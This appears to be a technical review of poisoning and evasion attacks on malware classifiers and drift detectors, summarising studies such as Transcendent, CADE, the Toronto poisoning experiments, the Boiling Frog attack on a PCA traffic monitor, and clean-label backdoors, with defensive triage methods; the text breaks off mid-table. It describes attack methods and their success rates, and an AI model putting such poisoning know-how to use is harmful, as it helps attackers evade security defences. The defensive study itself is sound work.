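Transcend, published in 2017, checks how well a file fits the class that the classifier has predicted for it. Barbero and colleagues gave the method a firmer theoretical basis and a faster version, Transcendent. Both borrow from conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new item among past ones. A nonconformity score α measures how badly a file fits a class, and the file's p-value for that class is

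p = (number of past files in the class with α at least as high as the new file's) / (number of past files in the class)

A low p-value means hardly any past files fitted the class as badly as the new one. Credibility is the p-value for the predicted class, and confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class.

For a classifier that draws a boundary between harmless and malicious files, a file's fit to a class can be how far it lies on that class's side of the boundary. Suppose there are 25 past files in each class, and a new file lies 0.6 units inside the harmless side. Eight of the past harmless files lie no deeper inside that side, so the new file's p-value for the harmless class is 8/25 = 0.32. Two of the past malicious files lie at least 0.6 units inside the harmless side, so the new file's p-value for the malicious class is 2/25 = 0.08. The classifier predicts "harmless"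 with a credibility of 0.32 and a confidence of 0.92. If the threshold for the harmless class is 0.10, Transcendent accepts the prediction. If the file were so near the boundary that only one past harmless file fit as badly, the credibility would be 0.04, and Transcendent would reject the prediction.

With this measure, a file much farther into the harmless side than any earlier one has a p-value of 25/25 = 1, even if nothing like it has been seen before. CADE would probably flag the same file because it is far from the harmless centroid.

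The original Transcend trains a new classifier for every training file, which Barbero and colleagues estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. One version of Transcendent, which sets aside a single part of the data to calculate p-values, took 11.5 hours. Another version, which divides the data into ten parts, trains ten models and takes a vote, took about 36 hours.

They trained a classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following four years. With no apps rejected, its average F1 score was below 0.5. On accepted apps, it was 0.76 with the single calibration set and 0.95 with the vote. When they set thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities instead, the averages were 0.39 and 0.53. The classifier would have caught none of the malware that the single-set version rejected.

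Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, well below the estimated capacity of 80, but the whole collection averaged only about 140 apps a day. Barbero and colleagues calibrated Transcendent to reject up to 15% of files, which would be up to 15,000 a day at the invented vendor. A vendor of that size can still use the threshold to withhold uncertain verdicts, but its analysts can review only the highest-ranked files.

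### The Toronto study

These experiments dealt with natural drift. Yang, Guo and colleagues assumed that the training data contained no poisoned or mislabelled files, and left attacks on CADE to later work. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) notes the same gap in methods for retraining detectors with few labels. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) measured how a drift classifier loses accuracy as poisoned samples accumulate, but it did not establish what happens when malware must get past both a classifier and a drift detector.

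*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, University of Toronto, August 2026) tested this combination on two public collections.

| | BODMAS (Windows programs) | AndroZoo (Android apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training data | 4,741 malicious, 17,565 harmless | 4,542 malicious, 40,947 harmless |
| New files from one later month | 2,494 malicious, 3,718 harmless | 406 malicious, 3,697 harmless |
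| Features | 2,381 | 16,978 |
| Features the attacker could change | 17 | Up to 500 |
| Poisoned files inserted | 100 to 1,000 | 500 to 4,000 |

The imagined vendor uses a neural network as its classifier and either CADE or Transcendent as its drift detector. The attacker knows a random 10% of the malicious and 10% of the harmless training files, and uses them to train stand-ins for the vendor's models. He uses the stand-ins to prepare one pattern of feature changes, which he adds to harmless files. This is clean-label poisoning, because an analyst labels these files correctly. The vendor retrains both the classifier and the detector on them, and the attacker then adds the same pattern to malware.

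Analysts inspect the 500 files that the detector ranks as most drifted each month, so the attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the detector ranks it below those 500. Yang, Lie and Papernot averaged their results over 30 runs.

Against the classifier alone, poisoning succeeded in up to 100% of cases, and on BODMAS 100 poisoned files were enough to reach that rate. But much of this success didn't depend on poisoning. The study also tested malware with the same patterns on an unpoisoned classifier. The next table compares the two results, with 1,000 poisoned files for BODMAS and 4,000 for AndroZoo. The ranges cover three stand-in models.

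| Data and size of the change | Malware missed by the clean classifier | Malware missed by the poisoned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BODMAS, smallest change | 78–79% | 74–86% |
| BODMAS, largest change | 96–100% | 91–100% |
| AndroZoo, 50 features | 71–72% | 87–88% |
| AndroZoo, 500 features | 95–99% | 99.6–100% |

Poisoning added about 15 percentage points to the attack's success rate when the attacker changed only 50 features of an Android app. With the largest changes, the attack had little room to improve, and with one of the stand-ins for BODMAS, poisoning made it less successful. The 100% figure is therefore better evidence of how easily an attacker can evade such a classifier than of what poisoning adds.

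When the malware also had to get past the detector, more poison could make the attack less successful, as happened with CADE and with a version of Transcendent built on the same kind of autoencoder. Yang, Lie and Papernot publish the combined success rates only as graphs. They describe the drop as clearest for an autoencoder with a small embedding and for the AndroZoo data.

The fall is of limited help to a defender, because an attacker who knows about it can insert fewer files. The largest amounts of poison also look unrealistic. If analysts review 500 files a month, 4,000 poisoned files would fill the entire queue for eight months.

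### Limited room near the harmless centroid

Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute the fall to the autoencoder's two competing tasks. It has to place harmless files, including the poisoned ones, close together. But its decoder also has to rebuild each file from its embedding, so different files need different positions. Space near the harmless centroid is limited, so as poisoned files fill it, the autoencoder learns to put files with the attacker's pattern further out. Malware with that pattern also moves outwards, where the detector is more likely to flag it.

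Their tables allow a partial check of this explanation. They give the average distance from the harmless centroid to files carrying the pattern, for one autoencoder that compresses each file to 8 numbers and another that compresses it to 128. Each cell below shows the distance with the fewest poisoned files, then with the most. Distances from different autoencoders are not on the same scale, so only the change within a cell matters.

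| Data and vendor's autoencoder | Pattern made with a stand-in classifier | With a stand-in 128-number autoencoder | With a stand-in 8-number autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS, 8 numbers | 1.77 to 1.67 | 1.05 to 1.78 | 1.15 to 2.33 |
| BODMAS, 128 numbers | 0.17 to 0.14 | 0.23 to 0.15 | 0.63 to 0.59 |
| AndroZoo, 8 numbers | 1.03 to 0.87 | 1.97 to 2.18 | 1.88 to 1.98 |
| AndroZoo, 128 numbers | 0.79 to 0.89 | 1.72 to 2.35 | 1.72 to 2.39 |

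The distance grew in seven of the twelve cases and shrank in five. Limited room explains the BODMAS results fairly well, because files moved outwards only in the smaller autoencoder. On AndroZoo the pattern is reversed. With the two autoencoder stand-ins, the distance grew by 37% to 39% in the larger autoencoder and by only 5% to 11% in the smaller one. The smaller autoencoder may already have run out of room with 500 poisoned files, the fewest in the AndroZoo experiments, but the tables aren't enough to confirm this. Limited room is a plausible cause, but a vendor can't assume that its own autoencoder will behave this way.

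The choice of autoencoder also mattered more than the amount of poison. On BODMAS, the average anomaly score for the harmless class ranged from 386 to 1,016 in the smaller autoencoder and from about 2 to 16 in the larger one. (These scores aren't directly comparable with CADE's threshold of 3.5, because the Toronto paper prints a different denominator in the formula.)

The study's design limits what a vendor can conclude from it. Every file added during retraining was poisoned. A real review queue would also contain unpoisoned new files, and nobody knows whether these would weaken the attack or the detector. The study tested only two drift detectors and one type of classifier. For Android apps, it assumed that the attacker could add any feature without breaking the app.

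The review budget was also generous. The 500 files made up 8% of the month's BODMAS files and 12% of the AndroZoo files, while the invented vendor can review only 0.08% of its intake. Malware can more easily stay out of a smaller queue, so a file that ranked among the 500 most drifted in Toronto might never reach an analyst at such a vendor.

### Designing the review queue

In the Toronto study, the poisoned files had correct labels, so better labelling would not have kept them out. This is a reason not to add files from the review queue to the training set automatically. A high drift score would send a file to an analyst, but the vendor would decide separately whether to train on it, based on its source, the number of similar files and the results of any poison filter. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* argues that retraining should use drifting samples and discard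 adversarial ones. A drift score alone can't separate the two, because both can be unusual.

Systems that train on the model's own predictions, such as *MORPH* (2024), need this separation even more because they risk self-poisoning. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an older system of this kind, on Android apps. It stayed fairly stable for most of a two-year test but deteriorated in the last four months as it learned from its own wrong labels. This is evidence against ingesting data unchecked under natural drift, but none of these studies tested a separate admission step against poisoning.

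An attacker could also fill the queue with unusual but harmless files, leaving analysts no time for other files. Eighty variants of one strange program would take them a whole day. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest grouping drifting files into clusters, so that analysts need to inspect only a few from each. They proposed this to save time and did not test it, but it would also make flooding the queue with variants less effective.

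Ranking samples by drift can overlook new files that resemble earlier ones. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) describes two drifted samples from a known malware family that were so similar to older malware that the system didn't select them for review. Skipping such files saves work when the classifier is right about them, but it also helps an attacker who can make malware resemble harmless files.

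Adding randomly chosen files to the queue would help, because an attacker can't lower a file's chance of random selection by changing its features. Suppose the invented vendor reserves 20 of its 80 daily reviews for random files. If an attacker sends 300 of the 100,000 daily files, the chance of picking at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^20 ≈ 6%

on any one day, and about 84% over 30 days. For an attack with 15 files a day, it is only 9% over 30 days. If those 15 files come through new accounts, which normally send 500 files a day, and the vendor draws all 20 random files from such accounts, the chance rises to about 45% on a single day. The analyst still has to recognise the file as suspicious, which is difficult if it is harmless and correctly labelled. These figures are calculations, and neither the Toronto study nor the CADE and Transcendent papers tested random selection as a defence against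 poisoning.

Experiments give some indirect support for using more than one detector. In tests without poisoning, Yang, Lie and Papernot found that very large changes could push malware far from the harmless centroid, where CADE tended to flag it. The same malware could lie far from the classifier's boundary, where Transcendent tended to accept it. Transcendent was easier to evade when it used the classifier's own internal features instead of the autoencoder's embedding. The study ran each detector separately, so it doesn't show how well two would work together. A vendor that adds a second detector also has to split its daily reviews between them. With 20 reserved for random files, each detector would get 30. And if both detectors learn from the same training set, one batch of poison could affect both.

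## Telling manipulation from ordinary change

When a drift score or a count raises an alarm, the vendor still has to work out whether someone changed the data to influence the model. This is harder in security than in most fields because attackers also cause much of the ordinary drift. Michel and colleagues point out that attackers change their tactics because defenders track them. A malware author who rewrites his program to avoid detection changes the incoming data, even if he isn't trying to influence how a model is trained.

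### Abrupt or gradual

In their joint guidance, NSA and its partner agencies say that drift is the more likely cause when a model's inputs or performance change slowly, and an attack is more likely when they change abruptly and dramatically. They reason that drift usually begins with small losses of accuracy that build up, while attackers often want large, quick changes in a model's behaviour. They give no figures on how often this rule holds.

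Their reasoning fits an attack meant to make a model useless, but it fits targeted attacks and backdoors poorly because the attacker wants nearly every verdict to stay the same and may have months to prepare.

Harmless changes can also be abrupt. The agencies' examples of drift are a field that switches from miles to kilometres, a new type of malware, and a merger that changes who opens which files. The switch in units happens overnight, and the other two can. At the invented vendor, an agent update that reports file sizes in kilobytes instead of bytes would divide one feature by 1,024 on every updated machine. A software maker's new release can change the features of thousands of harmless files within a day.

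A large new customer would look more suspicious than most attacks. If it enrols 2,000 machines that each send four files a day, the vendor's daily total rises by 8,000 files, or 1.6 standard deviations. The count from new accounts, which normally varies by about 50 files a day, rises by 160 standard deviations, compared with 20 for the attacker in the earlier example who sent 1,000 files through new accounts.

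Labels can change suddenly even when the cause is gradual. If a file needs five antivirus detections to be labeled malicious, a malware family may gain one detection a week and keep its harmless label for a month. When the fifth product starts detecting the family, all its files change label at once.

### Slow poisoning of a network monitor

The best-known evidence that slow changes can be hostile comes from *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009). Using data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 sites, they attacked a published method for detecting floods of traffic on an internet provider's backbone.

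The monitor records the traffic on every link at five-minute intervals. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the data varies most. On Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation. The monitor splits each new measurement y, after subtracting the average, into a part that lies along those directions and a remainder:

y = y_normal + y_rest, with an alarm if ‖y_rest‖² > Q

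Poisoning can defeat this method. Suppose traffic on a network's two links normally rises and falls together, so the main direction is (1, 1), and the alarm threshold Q is 30. A flood that adds 10 units to the second link alone leaves a squared remainder of 50 and triggers an alarm. If an attacker first makes the second link's traffic vary more, the main direction may turn to (1, 2). The same flood then leaves a squared remainder of only 20 and triggers no alarm.

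The attacker in the study sent extra traffic, called chaff, along the route he later planned to flood. In the most practical version, he could see only the link where his traffic entered the network, and he added

c_t = max(0, y_S(t) − α)^θ

where y_S(t) is that link's current traffic, α is usually its average, and θ sets the strength of the attack. He added chaff only when the link was already busy, which made the natural peaks higher.

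The provider retrained the monitor every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever the current monitor had flagged. The attacker could poison a single week or increase the chaff gradually over several weeks. Rubinstein and colleagues call the gradual version a Boiling Frog attack.

| Poisoning | Extra traffic | Floods missed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.67% |
| One week, attacker sees one link | 10% | 28% |
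| One week, attacker knows all present and future traffic | 10% | 38% |
| One week, same knowledge | 30% | Over 90% |
| Three weeks, gradual | Grows by 5% a week | 50% |
| Three weeks, gradual | Grows by 15% a week | Over 70% |

To reach a 50% miss rate within one week, the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18%. Over three weeks, he could reach the same miss rate in steps of 5%. The total volume is less certain, because the 2009 paper applies the growth rate to all traffic on the attacked links, while Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) applies it only to the chaff.

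Removing flagged traffic before each retraining gave little protection. When the extra traffic, or chaff, grew by 5% a week or less, the monitor rejected only about 5% of it. At 15% growth the monitor rejected much more at first, but after about a month the rejection rate fell to the same low level. Each week's monitor was trained on the chaff that the previous one had missed, so it was poor at detecting the next batch. Poisoning reduced false alarms as well as correct ones, so the operators might have thought the monitor was improving.

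The group's earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), reports that using more principal components did not help. Their replacement, also called ANTIDOTE, chooses its directions using the median absolute deviation (the robust measure of spread used earlier for daily counts) instead of the variance, so a minority of extreme measurements can do little to turn the main direction. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold from medians.

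Nelson reports that the two monitors performed about equally well on clean data. With 10% chaff, the original's balance between missed attacks and false alarms became much worse, while ANTIDOTE's changed only slightly. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) also reports that ANTIDOTE had a significantly lower false-alarm rate under poisoning. But a method that gives little weight to unusual data will probably also be slow to accept a new customer's legitimate traffic.

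Rubinstein and colleagues tested the gradual attacks on artificial traffic that had no natural drift from week to week. They had six months of real data, but it changed so much that the original monitor was unreliable even without an attacker. They reasonably defend the artificial data as an easy case in which the monitor should have succeeded. The study shows that gradual change can be hostile, but it doesn't test whether anyone could distinguish hostile change from natural drift, which the researchers describe as difficult.

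### Adversarial concept drift

In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) study false data that imitates a change or makes it harder to learn a real one. They argue that existing drift detectors can't tell hostile drift from natural drift because they only measure how much new data differs from old.

Their formula for incremental drift helps to show why. Between times t_1 and t_2, item j comes from the distribution

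p_j = (1 − α_j)D_0 + α_j D_1, where α_j = (j − t_1) / (t_2 − t_1)

so the old distribution D_0 gradually gives way to the new one, D_1. If D_1 is the data after software makers switch compilers, this is drift. If D_1 contains a fixed share of an attacker's files, the same formula describes gradual poisoning.

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish isolated false samples from those that form a coherent group. Isolated samples don't trigger a drift alarm, but they can distort what the model learns from a real change. An outlier filter may catch them if there are few, though they are harder to catch when an attacker sends them from several sources. A coherent group looks like a genuine new pattern, so outlier filters miss it. It can trigger a false drift alarm, or it can contradict a real change so strongly that the model fails to adapt.

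With many drift detectors, a false alarm can help an attacker. At the first warning, the system starts saving recent samples, and if the change continues, it trains a new model on them to replace the old one. An attacker who triggers the warning may therefore supply much of the new model's training data.

Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its inputs. For a sample with features x and label y, it measures the error

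R = √( Σ(x_i − x̃_i)² + Σ(y_k − ỹ_k)² )

where x̃ and ỹ are the rebuilt values, then averages R over each batch and follows its trend. Because R includes the label, familiar features with an unfamiliar label can raise it. The training method limits the influence of corrupted samples. Korycki and Krawczyk report high robustness on benchmark streams, but they expect poison to be a small and perhaps periodic part of the data while real drift keeps growing. A new malware family also starts small, and a Boiling Frog attack keeps growing.

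A vendor needs to compare natural drift with poisoning, but two of the 2026 studies each cover only one of them. Michel and colleagues examine drift, and the Toronto study covers poisoning. A direct test would put both into one stream and count how often a method mistakes drift for poisoning and poisoning for drift.

### Evidence of intent

The speed of a change is weak evidence of its cause, so an analyst has to look at other features, such as how many sources the change comes from. A popular program's new release reaches many unrelated customers, while attackers can send data only through accounts and machines they control. It is suspicious if 12 recently opened accounts supply 900 of 1,000 extra files, though a new customer would produce the same pattern. An attacker can avoid this pattern by using many accounts or taking over old ones.

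Timing can link seemingly unrelated accounts, for instance when 40 of them send similar files within a few minutes. A change that grows in steps matching the vendor's retraining dates is also suspicious, because ordinary drift is unlikely to follow that schedule. But simultaneous submissions can be innocent, since software updates also reach many machines at once. An attacker can also hide these patterns by adding random delays or by sending more when everyone else does, as the attacker in Rubinstein and colleagues' study did with chaff.

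Conflicts between independent sensors are stronger evidence of manipulation. Rubinstein and colleagues assumed that their attacker wouldn't falsify a router's traffic reports, since reports from neighbouring sites could expose him. Instead, he generated real traffic, which every honest sensor would have recorded. Because conflicts can also be accidental, analysts should check whether they are concentrated in the suspicious data.

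Conflicting labels are harder to interpret because antivirus products often disagree about new malware, though the disagreement usually fades as more of them recognise it. If the products keep flagging a group of files as malicious while the vendor's sandbox and analysts find nothing harmful, label spoofing becomes more likely. Attackers can avoid such conflicts by using clean-label poisoning.

The vendor can also examine how the new data would change its model. As in a source removal test, it trains one version with the suspicious batch and one without, then compares their scores for individual trusted files. If s_with and s_without are a file's malware scores from the two versions, the difference

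Δ = s_with − s_without

shows which way the batch pushes that file. A push towards the boundary between harmless and malicious verdicts matters most when it affects one popular app or one malware family and leaves everything else alone. In the Abilene attacks, the best place for chaff was the very route that the attacker planned to flood, so the direction of the change pointed to his target. But ordinary malware also moves towards the boundary as its authors try to evade detection. A patient attacker can keep each push small or push several unrelated files as decoys.

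Finally, analysts can look for an outside cause, such as a software release, a merger or a published report of a malware campaign. Failing to find one is weak evidence of manipulation, because no vendor hears about every new program or customer's plans. An attacker can also wait for a real event and hide malicious files among the legitimate ones, so finding a cause doesn't rule out manipulation. Korycki and Krawczyk warn about this case in particular, because the model has to adapt just when the poisoned data arrives.

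### How much the evidence adds

Bayes' theorem shows how to combine evidence with the fact that most alarms are harmless:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | ordinary change)

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose 1 in 200 of the invented vendor's alarms comes from an attack, so the odds are 1 to 199. If 80% of attacks and 40% of the ordinary changes that trigger alarms are abrupt, abruptness has a likelihood ratio of 2. It raises the probability of an attack from 0.5% to only about 1%.

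Suppose that new accounts supply most of the changed data in 50% of attacks and 5% of ordinary alarms. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds of an attack become 10 to 199, a probability of 10 / 209, or 4.8%. A second, independent piece of evidence with the same ratio raises the odds to 100 to 199 and the probability to 33%, so about two in three such alarms would still be harmless.

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both among attacks and among ordinary alarms. Suppose the second piece is a burst of files within one hour, which also occurs in 50% of attacks and 5% of ordinary alarms. Enrolling a new customer produces both new accounts and a burst, so perhaps 40% of ordinary alarms with new accounts also have a burst, compared with 60% of attacks with new accounts. The second ratio is then 60 / 40 = 1.5 instead of 10, and the probability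 rises from 4.8% to only 7%. If the two signs always occur together, the second does not change the probability.

Dependence can also strengthen the evidence. If 90% of attacks with new accounts include a burst, while the two signs are independent in ordinary alarms, the second ratio is 18 and the probability reaches 47%. The vendor should count how often the signs occur together in past alarms. It will have many harmless examples but few confirmed attacks, so the figures for attacks will be rough guesses.

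The starting figure is uncertain too. If only 1 alarm in 1,000 is hostile, the same two independent pieces of evidence give 9%, not 33%. Unrecognised attacks are recorded as harmless alarms, which makes the starting figure too low. Attackers also adapt, and if they come to use new accounts in only 10% of attacks, that sign's ratio falls from 10 to 2.

A low probability can still justify holding a batch back from training. If a needless delay costs h and training on poison costs d, holding the batch is cheaper on average when the probability of an attack exceeds

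h / (h + d)

If poisoned data does 50 times as much harm as a delay, a delay is justified once the probability of poisoning reaches about 2%, so one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 is enough. Banning a customer would require far stronger evidence. The vendor should also count the harm of learning about new malware late, because an attacker could trigger alarms to cause such delays.

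### Investigating one alarm

Cheap checks should come first, especially those that could explain the whole change. The times below are rough estimates for the invented vendor.

| Order | Check | Time | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare agent versions, units and data formats | Minutes | An update or a software fault |
| 2 | Check signatures, hashes and the intake log | Minutes | Tampering or loss after arrival |
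| 3 | Divide the change by source, account age and arrival time | Under an hour | A few sources behind most of it |
| 4 | Look for new customers, software releases and malware reports | Hours | An outside cause |
| 5 | Compare independent sensors and re-scan some of the files | Hours to a day | False records or doubtful labels |
| 6 | Have analysts open 20 of the unusual files and 20 ordinary ones from the same sources | A day | Files built for a purpose |
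| 7 | Train with and without the batch, or run source removal tests | Days | A push towards a particular target |

An analyst can stop early if an ordinary cause accounts for the entire change. If file sizes match the old distribution once converted from kilobytes back to bytes, the agent update is enough to explain that alarm. But suppose the new customer is expected to add 8,000 files a day and the actual increase is 8,300. The extra 300 may be chance variation, or an attacker may have used the customer's arrival as cover. The analyst should check whether the extra files came from the customer's machines before closing the alarm.

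If a hash check fails at step 2, the vendor has evidence that somebody or something altered stored data, and it should investigate a possible intrusion before spending days on statistics. Passing the check doesn't rule out manipulation in the files themselves.

Some alarms will remain unexplained after all seven checks. The vendor should record them as unresolved, because counting them as harmless would bias its estimates for later alarms.

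### A baseline that stays fixed

Checking alarms doesn't help if a gradual attack never triggers one. Short memory makes this more likely. Suppose a detector flags anything farther than a distance R from the average of its last 1,000 samples, and an attacker keeps adding points just inside the limit on one side. Each point moves the average by at least R / 1,000, so he needs at most 5,000 points to move it by 5R. If the detector instead keeps all past data, starting with the same 1,000 samples, he needs about

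1,000 × (e⁵ − 1) ≈ 147,000

Both figures are for the case where no honest data arrives in the meantime. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) derives limits for such attacks, including cases where the attacker controls only a fixed share of the traffic. A detector with unlimited memory also adapts more slowly to legitimate changes.

A vendor can let its detector adapt to new data while separately comparing that data with a fixed old baseline. Suppose a measure, such as the share of packed files, changes naturally by a random amount each month, with a standard deviation of s. Some of these changes cancel out, so after m months the total change has a standard deviation of s√m. An attacker who pushes the measure by g every month in the same direction moves it by gm, which eventually exceeds the natural variation.

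Comparing the data with an older baseline causes many false alarms if the vendor keeps the limits it uses for monthly comparisons. With 200 measures and limits at 3s, comparing each month with the previous one gives about one false alarm every two months. Comparing the data with a baseline from 12 months ago gives about 77 at once, because 39% of the measures will have drifted beyond the limit.

Widening the limit to 3s√m restores the old false-alarm rate but delays detection. The attacker's push reaches the limit when gm = 3s√m, or after

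m = 9(s / g)²

months. A push as large as an ordinary month's change takes nine months to reach the limit, and one half as large takes three years. The Boiling Frog attacks needed only three retrainings, so a fixed baseline would catch such an attack in time only if its steps were larger than normal variation. Natural trends that continue in one direction, such as a steady rise in signed software, will also exceed the limit and need an explanation each time.

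The vendor eventually has to replace a baseline that is too old to be useful. If it does so automatically, an attacker could move the baseline in stages. It is safer to keep the old baseline, review the accumulated changes by source, and build the new one from files whose labels did not change when the files were re-scanned.

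## Filtering suspicious samples before training

Most files in a suspicious batch are usually clean, and a vendor that holds back the whole batch loses them too. Filters are meant to remove only the poisoned files. *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, groups them by whether they act before, during or after training. Filters act before the final training run, although several need a provisional model trained on the suspect data. They need far less computation than RONI, which retrains the model for every sample, but each relies on an assumption about how poisoned files differ from clean ones.

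### What each filter assumes

Outlier removal assumes that harmful poison lies far from clean data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five versions. The simplest measures how far a file lies from the centre of its class. If μ_y is the average feature list of the files with label y, the filter removes a file with features x when

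‖x − μ_y‖ > r_y

where r_y is a chosen limit. Another version measures only the file's position along the line between the two class centres. Suppose harmless files vary by up to 8 units in features that have nothing to do with malware, but by only 3 along that line. A file labelled harmless that lies 6 units towards the malicious centre passes a distance limit of 8 but fails a limit of 3 along the line. The remaining versions remove files that a provisional model fits badly, files outside the main directions of variation (as in the Abilene monitor), and files far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

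In the AndroVenom experiments, the false TikTok copies got past a nearest-neighbour label check. This check assumes that each falsely labelled sample is surrounded by correctly labelled ones. With 11 neighbours, seven false copies of one app are enough to defeat it, because six of each copy's 11 neighbours share its label. Clean-label poison usually passes too, since its labels are correct.

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes two further methods that examine a neural network's activations, the values that a file produces in the network's last hidden layer. One of them, activation clustering, splits the activations into two groups and discards the smaller one, on the assumption that poisoned files form a separate minority. But a rare kind of legitimate software can also form such a group.

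The spectral signatures method finds the direction v in which the activations vary most. With h as a file's activations and h̄ as the average, it gives the file the score

((h − h̄) · v)²

and removes the files with the highest scores. This works only if the poison has enough influence on v. A group that makes up a share ε of the data and lies a distance d from the rest adds about ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in its direction. Suppose clean data has a variance of 4 in its most variable direction and 1 in the direction where the poison differs. At a poison fraction of 1%, the poison must lie more than 17 units away before its direction becomes the most variable. At 0.015%, it must lie about 141 units away. Rescaling the data so that clean files vary equally in all directions helps, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that such normalisation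 exposes poison that standard PCA misses.

A vendor can also train several models on different data or different features and keep only the files on which the models agree. This assumes the poison won't cause the same errors in all of them. One such method, nested training, has been used on malware and network traffic, but Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues describe it as resource-intensive and harmful to the final model's performance.

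### The Prague study

In May 2026, Dolejš and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague tested a filter based on agreement. They combined Windows programs with feature lists from EMBER2024 and removed near-duplicates. They used 40% of the data to train the vendor's model, 20% as the incoming feed, 20% to train the filter and 20% for the final test. Each part had equal numbers of harmless and malicious files. The preliminary results come from a subset of 12,500 programs.

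The poison was malware altered to look harmless. In the main experiment, all of it entered the training set with false labels.

| Alteration | Poison fraction | Recall | False alarms | Area under the curve | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.992 | 0.597 |
| Slight | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.992 | 0.794 |
| Heaviest | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.992 | 0.700 |

Slightly altered files did the most damage, although there were fewer of them. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that these files lay closer to the model's decision boundary.

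However, the area under the curve, which measures how well the model ranks malicious files above harmless ones across all thresholds, barely changed. The threshold rose sharply, and both false alarms and recall fell. Much of the lost recall may therefore come from the stricter threshold rather than a reduced ability to recognise malware. The researchers calibrated the vendor's model for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. At a poison fraction of 2.85%, more than 5% of the files labelled harmless are actually malware. If the model still gives these files high scores, they count as false alarms during calibration, and the threshold has to rise to exclude them.

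A vendor could partly repair this kind of damage by resetting the threshold on a trusted set. The amount of detection this would recover is uncertain, because the area under the curve gives little weight to the low false-alarm rates that matter to vendors. Comparing recall at equal false-alarm rates would show how much, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

Dolejš and colleagues report that performance stayed stable when the altered malware was correctly labelled, but they don't publish the figures. That fits Košťál and Jureček's finding that correctly labelled altered malware generally improves a classifier.

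The filter consisted of three LightGBM models, one using the distribution of byte values, one using content (strings and libraries), and one using the file's structure. A file entered the training set only if all three agreed. On the most heavily altered malware, the structural model alone caught 94.2%, the byte model 25.0% and the content model 18.4%. Together they caught 95.6%, so the other two added only 1.4 percentage points to the structural model's result. The alterations changed the files' structure, so an attack that left the structure alone might get past the filter far more often.

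The 95.6% is also weak evidence of how well the filter catches the slightly altered files that caused the damage, because the study gives no exact catch rate for them. The study doesn't report the recall of a model trained on the filtered data either. The filter also had its own clean training set, half as large as the vendor's, which is a lot of verified data for a real company to collect.

### What the filter costs

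The filter kept 84.5% of clean files. Suppose the invented vendor receives 1,000 heavily altered samples among its 100,000 daily files. The filter stops 956 of them, but it also rejects

99,000 × 0.155 = 15,345

clean files. Only 956 of the 16,301 rejected files, or about 6%, are poison. The 44 poisoned files that get through make up about 0.05% of the accepted data, down from 1%.

The vendor's analysts can open 80 files a day, so reviewing one day's rejections would take them more than 200 days. A random 80 of the rejected files would include about five poisoned ones, compared with about one in a random 80 from the whole intake, so the filter is useful for choosing what to review. If there were only 15 poisoned files a day, reviewing 80 rejected files a day would find one about every two weeks.

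The rejected 15% of clean data is probably not a random sample, because models tend to classify unfamiliar files differently, including the new malware and new software that the vendor retrains to learn about. A random loss of that size might be acceptable. Instead of deleting unfamiliar files, the vendor could hold them until a later re-scan, but it would then learn about them late.

### Backdoors that resemble harmless software

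Clean-label backdoors leave fewer signs of poisoning for a filter to detect. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues used a method for explaining a model's verdicts to choose triggers, which they added to harmless files. Two antivirus products still classified the altered files as harmless, so their labels stayed correct. The next table shows how much malware with the trigger the poisoned models still caught, counting only malware that a clean model had caught without the trigger.

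| Model and files | Limits on the attacker | Poison fraction | Triggered malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, Windows | Few, 8 features changed | 0.25% | Under 50% |
| LightGBM, Windows | Few, 8 features changed | 1% | Under 3% |
| Neural network, Windows | Few, 32 features changed | 1% | 5% |
| LightGBM, Windows | Only 17 safely editable features | 1% | 56–83% |
| Random forest, PDF files | Files must keep working | 1.5% | 21% |
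| Linear model, Android | Apps must keep working | 2% | 43% |

For the LightGBM model, accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. The rows with few limits are a worst case, because an attacker can't set most of those features freely in a working program. Even with the 17 editable features, only 61% to 66% of the successfully altered malware files kept their malicious function.

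Severi, Meyer and colleagues then tested three filters on about 300,000 files labelled harmless, 6,000 of which were poisoned. The filters were an adapted version of spectral signatures, a clustering method that finds dense groups, and Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and flags files that end up alone after only a few splits. They compared a conspicuous trigger, made of rare feature values, with one that blended in with harmless software.

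| Filter | Conspicuous: poison removed | Clean files removed | Malware caught afterwards | Blended: poison removed | Clean files removed | Malware caught afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 59% | 0 | 0 | 83% |
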